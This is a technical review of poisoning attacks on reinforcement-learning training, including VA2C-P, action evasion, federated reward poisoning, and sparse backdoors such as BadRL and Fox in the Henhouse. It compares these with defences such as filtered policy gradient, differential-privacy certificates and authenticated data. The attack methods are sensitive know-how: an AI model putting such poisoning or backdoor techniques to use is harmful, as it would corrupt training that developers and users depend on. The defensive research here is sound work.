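To compare the attacks under the same rules, Xu and colleagues added their own action-evasion attack to Sun and colleagues' code, leaving its training and attack procedures unchanged. They used the black-box version of VA2C-P and held both attacks to VA2C-P's limit on the root-mean-square change to the rewards in each batch, with ε = 1. The learner was PPO, trained for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps on Swimmer, a task in which a simulated robot swims forwards. The table gives the average reward per episode over training, from 10 repetitions.

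| Attack | Average reward | Drop from clean training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.07 | – |
| VA2C-P, black-box | 25.49 | 15% |
| Action evasion, random π† | 14.75 | 51% |
| Action evasion, medium-quality π† | 7.08 | 76% |
| Action evasion, expert π† | −2.16 | 107% |

The fair comparison is with a random π†, because the stronger versions require a policy that already performs well on the task, which an attacker without prior knowledge of the environment wouldn't have. With a random π†, action evasion still did more than three times as much damage as VA2C-P. It also took 135.7 seconds to compute, while VA2C-P took 7,049.5 seconds, or nearly 12 seconds per episode.

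VA2C-P's result looks even weaker given how much the attacker could change the rewards. Xu and colleagues put the best Swimmer policy at about 120 points per episode, or 0.12 per step. With ε = 1, the attacker could change every reward in a batch by 1, about eight times the best policy's reward per step, but it lowered the average reward by only 15%.

One possible reason is that VA2C-P designs each change only for the next update, so the false rewards in one batch may push the policy in a different direction from those in the next. Action evasion penalises the same actions in every batch, so its effects accumulate. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

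The comparison covers only one task and one learner, both chosen by Xu and colleagues, who proposed the rival attack. It leaves out the white-box version of VA2C-P, which should be at least as strong as the version tested. Sun and colleagues' implementation of PPO also learned Swimmer less well than the one Xu and colleagues used elsewhere. Most importantly, the comparison probably didn't test how well VA2C-P chooses which updates to poison. Xu and colleagues write that they set K = 1, where K is the number of batches, but that can't be right for a run with 600 episodes and an update after each one. They most likely meant C/K = 1, which would let the attacker poison every update and leave VA2C-P no choice to make.

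### What later attacks kept

*Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts the idea of an attacker with its own critic. In federated training, several agents learn separately and a coordinator combines their models, so the agents don't have to share their data. An attack like VA2C-P on a single agent would probably do less harm here because the coordinator averages the models. If ten agents contribute equally, a poisoned change to one agent's parameters moves the shared model only a tenth as far.

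The federated attacker therefore targets the shared model instead of a single learner's next policy. When agents have a value network as well as a policy, it trains a public critic and a private one, and uses them to lower the performance of the model the coordinator sends out each round. The access it needs is also easier to get than VA2C-P's, because it corrupts training from a participating agent and doesn't have to intercept anyone else's data.

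Other researchers also tried to corrupt little data, but to cause a different kind of damage. A backdoor attack trains the agent to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular pattern in what it sees, and then to misbehave. Cui, Han and colleagues argue in *BadRL* that earlier backdoor attacks were resource-intensive and easy to detect because they poisoned so heavily. Their attack poisons very sparsely, both during training and when the attacker later activates the backdoor.

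*Fox in the Henhouse*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, drops VA2C-P's least realistic assumption, that the attacker can rewrite the learner's data. Developers often download ready-made agents to train their own agent against. The attacker supplies one that plants the backdoor using only legal moves in the shared environment, subtly rewarding the victim's bad habits. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its peak and cut the victim's reward by 80%. The 3% differs from VA2C-P's budget because the attacker never edits a batch and can't choose which updates to poison.

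Sun and colleagues link to their code on the paper's web page, but Xu and colleagues' Swimmer experiment appears to be the only published rerun with separate figures for VA2C-P. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between VA2C-P and AC-P, the only direct test of whether choosing vulnerable updates helps. No published attack on language-model training appears to choose which updates to poison by how easily they can be disturbed.

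## Which defences would apply

Sun and colleagues test no defence against VA2C-P, and nobody else appears to have tested a published one. A defence's assumptions about the attacker are the best guide to how well it would work.

VA2C-P leaves most updates clean and uses the attacker's budget on the rest, where it can alter every step of the batch by a small amount. A defence that looks for a few strange samples among many normal ones may miss the attack, because a poisoned batch may contain no normal samples for comparison and none that look strange.

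### Filtering out corrupted episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who is in most ways stronger than VA2C-P's. This attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, watches every step, and can change any reward or next state to any value. The only limit is that the attacker can corrupt at most a fraction q of the training episodes.

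Under these rules, no learner can be completely safe. The proof uses a choice between two actions. When q = 0.1, one action leads to a permanently rewarding state half the time, and the other does so 45% of the time in one environment and 55% in another. By corrupting a tenth of the episodes, the attacker can make the first environment look like the second, so the learner cannot know which action is better. In general, every algorithm has some environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it falls short of the best policy by at least q/(2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1, that is 5 points out of a possible 100. The proof needs an attacker who can swap one state for another, which VA2C-P's attack power may not allow, so a defender might do better against VA2C-P.

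Their defence, Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), modifies an algorithm called natural policy gradient. At each update, that algorithm gathers a batch of episodes, fits a linear model to the action values and uses the fitted weights as the direction of the update. FPG makes the fitting step robust:

1. It fits the model to every sample in the batch.
2. It computes how each sample pulls on the fit.
3. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and scores each sample by how far its pull deviates from the average in that direction.
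4. If the average score is low, it stops. Otherwise it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, discards the samples above it and starts again.

This defence works only if most samples are uncorrupted, because otherwise the corrupted ones determine the average. The guarantee for a single update requires the corrupted share of the batch to be below a fixed threshold, and one of the supporting lemmas assumes it is at most 1/16. VA2C-P can corrupt every sample in a batch it poisons. When Sun and colleagues attacked vanilla policy gradient and PPO, each batch was a single episode, so there were no other episodes to compare it with.

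The guarantee for the whole training run still covers such attacks. The proof sets aside the updates above the threshold and counts each as a limited loss. The loss is limited because the algorithm caps the size of the fitted weights, which restricts how far one update can move the policy. This cap, rather than the filter, would provide most of the protection against VA2C-P.

The guarantee is also too loose to help at realistic attack budgets. FPG ends up within the order of q^(1/4) of the best policy. If the false rewards stay in the same range as the true ones, as they can when the changes are small, even the unfiltered algorithm gets within the order of √q. But with two actions, finitely many states and γ = 0.99, this second bound is at best about √(2q/(1 − γ)⁵), ignoring constant factors. It is below 100, the largest possible total reward, only if the attacker corrupts fewer than one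 episode in two million.

Both results also assume that the learner can start episodes in a range of states that covers those the best policy would visit. They therefore leave out much of the danger of poisoning, which is that an agent never returns to states it has wrongly learned to avoid. For a variant that explores on its own, Zhang and colleagues prove only a bound of order d²q^(1/7), where d is the number of features in the linear model.

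FPG performed much better in experiments than its theory guarantees. Zhang and colleagues built it into TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and tested it on six simulated control tasks with three random seeds each. In 1% of episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Plain TRPO failed completely, but FPG performed as well as TRPO did on clean data. In a HalfCheetah run with a multiplier of 100, FPG learned to run forwards, whereas TRPO learned to run backwards.

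Xu and colleagues object that reversing rewards is a weak attack, and that tests relying on it can give a false sense of security. In their own runs, reversing rewards did about as much harm as corrupting steps at random. But they reversed the rewards without enlarging them, so their attack was milder than the one that defeated TRPO.

I think the objection still holds, but for a different reason. Huge false rewards are the easiest to filter out. On the Humanoid task, FPG detected more of the false data as the multiplier grew, and at multipliers of 1 to 4 plain TRPO still worked without a filter. The tests therefore didn't include an attack that was both subtle and harmful, as VA2C-P is meant to be.

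### Planning for the worst true reward

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible while making a target policy better than any other by a set margin. The learner sees only the falsified rewards, but because the attacker changes no more than necessary, these narrow down what the true rewards could be. The learner considers every set of true rewards that could have led to the falsified ones and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

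Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the learner sees rewards of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0. The attacker wants its target action to lead every other action by at least 0.1, and it keeps the sum of squared changes to the rewards as small as possible. The third action trails by much more than 0.1, so the attacker had no reason to change its reward. The second trails by exactly 0.1, so the attacker may have lowered its reward by some amount x and raised the first action's reward by x. Their true rewards would then be 4.9 + x and 5.0 − x. Always taking the first action could earn far less than 5.0 if x is large, but taking each of the two half the time earns an average of 4.95 whatever x is.

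Banihashem and colleagues prove lower bounds on the true reward of their defence policies, and limits on how much worse those policies can be than the attacker's target policy. They cover both the case where the margin is known and the case where it is unknown.

VA2C-P doesn't leave the same clues. Its attacker doesn't look for the smallest change that works and falsifies only some batches, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards from one batch to the next. The attacker can also falsify states. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika and colleagues, 2023) deals with online learners and attackers who adapt, which is closer to VA2C-P's setting, but it still covers only reward poisoning.

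### When the attacker is too weak

Some tasks resist reward poisoning without any defence, because the attacker can't change the rewards enough to make a bad policy look good. Under VA2C-P's limit on reward changes, the total reward of an n-step episode can shift by at most nε. In CartPole with ε = 0.1, a good 200-step episode still appears to earn at least 180, while a bad 20-step episode appears to earn at most 22. A learner that compared whole episodes would still rank the good policy higher.

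*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) tightly characterises reward poisoning in linear MDPs, environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear functions of known features. Deep reinforcement learning tasks rarely have this structure.

An attacker can also do harm without changing which policy looks best. VA2C-P can slow learning by poisoning individual updates, and an agent with only 1,000 updates may never make up the lost progress.

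### Certificates from noisy training

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) object that most theoretical guarantees measure the distance to an optimal policy that nobody can obtain in practice. They instead compute the reward a particular trained agent would still earn if an attacker had poisoned a given amount of its data.

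One defence uses differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing individual records. The training algorithm adds random noise to each parameter update, so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. This also limits the harm a false record can do.

Suppose that changing r records raises the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^λ, plus a tiny amount β. Then

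J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−λ) · [J(clean) − bβ]

where J is the expected total reward and b is its largest possible value. If β is negligible, the agent keeps at least half its reward as long as λ is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Since λ grows with r, the defender looks for the largest r that keeps λ below this limit. More noise allows a larger r but produces a worse policy.

The attacker may add, delete or rewrite any r steps, or any r whole trajectories, depending on the version of the defence. The certificate covers changes of any size.

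Liu and colleagues tested the method on fixed data sets of two million steps each. They certified a loss of less than 50% with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned on the Atari game Freeway and 2.05% on Breakout. The corresponding figures they give for COPA, an earlier method, are 0.008% and 0.0075%.

This comparison looks doubtful. The Freeway data set has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The COPA figure may come from a larger data set, or the percent sign may be a mistake, in which case the figure is 0.8% and the improvement is about ninefold, not 900-fold. COPA also certifies only particular runs of the game, and Liu and colleagues had to cut these to 400 steps in Freeway because COPA needs so much computation.

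They also measured how many poisoned trajectories an agent could tolerate before its action in a given state might change. This comparison is fairer because the two methods had similar scores on clean data. For DQN agents, the average on Freeway was 58.7 trajectories, compared with 10.1 for COPA, but on Breakout it was only 7.6, compared with 6.6.

The noise can lower an agent's clean score. On Breakout, DQN's clean score fell from 385 without noise to 367, 321 and 268 as the noise increased. The certificate is relative to the reduced score, so an agent that kept half of 268 would have about a third of the noise-free score.

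The certificate doesn't directly apply to online training. It compares two training runs whose data differ in at most r records. In a fixed data set, changing some records doesn't change the others. In online training, an attack on update 10 changes the policy that gathers batch 11, which changes the next policy, and so on. Nearly all of the remaining 990 batches could differ from those of a clean run, so a single attack could exceed the limit of r records.

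In principle, the learner could avoid this by adding enough noise to each update to hide the effect of a whole batch. Later batches depend on a poisoned one only through the policy it produced, and differential privacy also protects anything computed from a protected result, so only the C poisoned updates would count against the allowance.

But the noise would have to be so large that it would almost certainly prevent learning. Suppose the learner caps the length of each parameter update at B, so that a poisoned update can differ from a clean one by up to 2B. By a standard bound, keeping the loss from 100 poisoned updates below half the maximum reward would require noise with a standard deviation of 20B in every parameter, twenty times the length of the largest permitted update. The noise could be smaller if a weak attack power kept poisoned updates close to clean ones. I am inferring this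 extension, because Liu and colleagues' theorems cover only fixed data sets.

### Training against an attacker

Sun and colleagues mention earlier work by Pinto and colleagues, who trained agents to withstand an adversary that interferes with their actions. Doing the same for poisoning would be harder because the defender has to improve the learning algorithm, not just one policy, so each practice round would be a complete training run under attack. Practising against VA2C-P would take a lot of computing, and Xu and colleagues' action-evasion attack did more harm with less computing.

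### Protecting the data

Sun and colleagues compare the attack to a man-in-the-middle attack in cryptography, in which someone intercepts and alters messages between two parties. The usual defence is authentication. The environment attaches a code to each state and reward, computed with a secret key, and the learner rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This detects any change in transit, however small or well timed. It fails if the attacker has the key or can write to the learner's memory. It also can't detect events that were fake from the start, such as clicks from fake accounts.

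Storing each step as soon as it happens would also help. VA2C-P's attacker designs the changes after seeing the whole batch, and by then the learner would already hold the true data. To change that data, the attacker would have to break into the learner's storage, which Sun and colleagues also consider possible.

Simple checks would catch some changes. CartPole gives a reward of exactly 1 per step, so a value of 0.9 must be false. If the reward is a known function of the state and action, the learner can recompute it, although this won't reveal a falsified state that comes with a matching reward.

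If checking every reward would take too much time or computation, the learner could compare a random sample of them with a trusted copy. Suppose the attacker alters only 2 of the 200 rewards in each of 100 batches, and the learner checks 10 random rewards per batch. Each batch has about a 90% chance of escaping detection, but the chance that all 100 escape is less than 1 in 20,000. On average, about nine poisoned batches would go undetected before the learner caught one. If the attacker altered every reward in a batch, checking one reward would reveal the attack.

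### Finding fragile updates before the attacker does

A learner could also use the stability radius, the smallest attack power that moves an update's result by more than δ, to find its fragile updates. It has access to its own policy and algorithm, so it can run the same search as the attacker.

The method works even if the batch the learner receives has already been poisoned. If the attack power is at most ε, the true batch is within ε of the received one. If no batch within that distance would change the result by more than δ, the true batch wouldn't either, and the learner can safely accept the update. Otherwise, it can take a smaller step, verify the data or discard the batch.

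For the simplest form of vanilla policy gradient, with one episode per batch, the learner can calculate the effect of a reward attack exactly, because the parameter step is proportional to the episode's total reward. In a 200-step CartPole episode with ε = 0.1, the attacker can change that total by at most 20 out of 200, so the step changes by at most 10%. For PPO, the learner would have to search for harmful batches, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

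The search would require about as much computation from the learner as from the attacker. Discarding fragile updates could also slow learning, especially if many of them come early in training, when the agent has the most to learn.

The stability radius would be better used to decide which batches to verify. VA2C-P's attacker prefers fragile updates, so the learner would check the batches most likely to be poisoned. An attacker who knew this could switch to more stable updates, but would probably do less harm. Sun and colleagues use the radius only to measure vulnerability and guide attacks, so its value as a defence is untested.

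A less demanding option is to limit how far any update can move the policy. If the clean and poisoned updates each keep the new policy within 0.01 of the current one in every state, the two resulting policies are at most 0.02 apart. TRPO does something similar, but it limits the average change across states rather than the largest. A strict limit slows learning, and the harm from many poisoned updates can still add up.

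### How the defences compare

The last column is a judgement based on each defence's assumptions, not on tests against VA2C-P.

| Defence | Assumed attacker | Guarantee or result | Fit to VA2C-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | Rewrites rewards and next states freely in a fraction q of episodes | Within the order of q^(1/4) of the best policy; withstood large false rewards in 1% of episodes | Weak: the filter needs mostly clean batches |
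| Worst-case planning (Banihashem and colleagues) | Makes the smallest reward change that installs a target policy | Lower bound on true reward | Poor: VA2C-P leaves no such clues |
| Differential privacy (Liu and colleagues) | Rewrites a limited number of steps or trajectories in a fixed data set | Under 50% loss with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned on Freeway, 2.05% on Breakout | Covers small changes, but not online training |
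| Authenticated data | Alters data in transit without the key | Detects any change in transit | Good, unless the attacker is inside the learner's system |
| Random checks | Cannot alter the trusted copy | Very likely to detect a long attack | Good, where a trusted copy exists |
| Stability checks by the learner | Stays within a known attack power ε | Limits the effect of each accepted update, if the search is exhaustive | Close, but expensive and untested |
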